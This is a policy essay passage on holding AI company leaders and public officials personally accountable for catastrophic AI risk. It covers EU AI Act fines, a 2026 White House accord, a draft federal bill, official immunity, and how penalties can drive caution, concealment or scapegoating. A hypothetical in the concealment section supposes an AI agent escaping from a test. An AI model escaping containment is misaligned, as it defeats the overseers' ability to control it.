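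Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Foreign companies must appoint a representative, which can itself be a company. Companies that sign the voluntary code accompanying the Act agree to decide which of their managers are responsible for the most serious risks. The code has no personal penalty, unlike the British banking regime, which also starts by assigning responsibility to managers.

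The White House Accord of September 2026 is less a personal commitment than a corporate one, although six technology executives signed it: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the commitment as one that "each of our companies" makes. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board.

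President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's objection that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound. Signing could still have personal consequences, because if a company ignores its auditor and an accident follows, journalists and lawyers will quote the promise back to the person who signed it.

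Anthropic's draft federal bill also leaves executives out. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties for large developers and for registered outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could ask a judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Such an order could work even on an overconfident leader whom no penalty would deter, because it does not depend on fear of punishment.

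### Presidents and legislators

Governments can punish company leaders more easily than policymakers. Nobody can sue or prosecute a US senator for how she votes. The Constitution took this protection from English law, where it guarded members of Parliament against the king. In 1629 Charles I imprisoned Sir John Eliot and other members for what they had done in the House of Commons, and Eliot died in the Tower of London three years later. If senators could go to prison for a vote that turned out badly, whichever party controlled the prosecutors could use that threat against the other.

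American presidents are immune from lawsuits over their official acts and, since 2024, from much criminal prosecution. Lower officials have weaker protection. People can sue them for violating clearly established rights, but the government replaces them as the defendant in most negligence claims over their work, and courts usually dismiss those that concern a policy judgment. In 1949 Judge Learned Hand defended immunity for officials by warning that the risk of a trial would "dampen the ardor of all but the most resolute".

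Other countries have tried ministers for policy failures, with little result. In 1999 a special French court tried the former prime minister Laurent Fabius and two of his ministers over delays in testing donated blood for HIV. It acquitted Fabius and one minister, and convicted the other without punishing him. In 2012 Iceland convicted its former prime minister Geir Haarde on one charge connected with the collapse of its banks, also without punishing him.

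A public record is a milder stake that is compatible with immunity. If the senator's vote on an AI licence is recorded, voters can hold it against her even if it didn't change the result. Fathers in Congress may have felt a similar pressure when they voted on conscription.

Governments can also require particular officials to vouch for safety in writing. The directors of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories each sign a yearly letter on whether the weapons are safe and reliable. A similar rule for AI could require the head of an agency to sign a statement that she had read the test results and considered a model safe enough to release. She would probably read the results more carefully if a false statement were a crime.

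In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed that each relevant federal agency send the White House a yearly plan on catastrophic risks, with experts' estimates and proposals for reducing them. Having to give reasons should make officials think harder and consult more experts, and published reports would bring pressure from Congress and the public. But he notes that existing White House planning requirements have become mostly "rote" and have had little practical effect. A yearly AI letter could also become rote and have little effect unless somebody outside the agency checks it.

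Official inquiries often report after the people responsible have left office. In November 2025 Britain's Covid-19 inquiry concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Boris Johnson had resigned as prime minister more than three years before, and the inquiry had no power to punish him. The prospect of an inquiry might still influence a leader who cares about his place in history, but no one could hold an inquiry after human extinction.

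### Caution, concealment and blame

Personal penalties could make leaders too careful. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for falsely reassuring people before an earthquake that killed about 300 in L'Aquila. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later, but experts elsewhere had learned that they risked less by raising a false alarm than by giving false reassurance. An AI regulator who could go to prison for approving a dangerous model, but faced no penalty for delaying a medical one, would have the same reason to reject every model.

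This worry is weaker for company leaders. They may gain far more than other people from going fast, so a penalty could bring their ratio of gains to costs closer to the public's, the comparison that matters in Jackson and Morelli's model. Weil adds that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, should stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, provided the company collects most of those benefits. He would use subsidies and prizes to reward companies for the benefits they don't collect.

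A more serious problem is that penalties can encourage concealment. Suppose a leader learns that an AI agent has escaped from a test. Reporting it will cost him $10 million. Hiding it carries a 15% chance of a $50 million penalty, which averages $7.5 million, so he hides it. If the law cuts the penalty for a prompt report to $2 million, he reports it. American aviation has used a similar incentive since 1976. Pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential system within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension.

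Very harsh penalties encourage leaders to hide AI escapes. A leader who already expects to be ruined if anyone discovers the first escape has little to lose by hiding a second, which is a form of gambling for resurrection.

A company may also arrange for somebody junior to take the blame. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, American prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The British regime makes this harder by requiring banks to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Even so, regulators fined TSB's chief information officer over the failed upgrade, but not its chief executive at the time.

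Good people might also refuse the job or leave it. In 2014 two directors of HSBC's British arm reportedly decided to leave because of the coming criminal penalties for bankers. The head of Italy's national risk commission resigned the day after the L'Aquila verdict. In AI, the people who leave may be those who take the danger most seriously, as some did at OceanGate. A careful engineer has reason to stay away if the law punishes bad results, but much less reason if it punishes only hiding test results.
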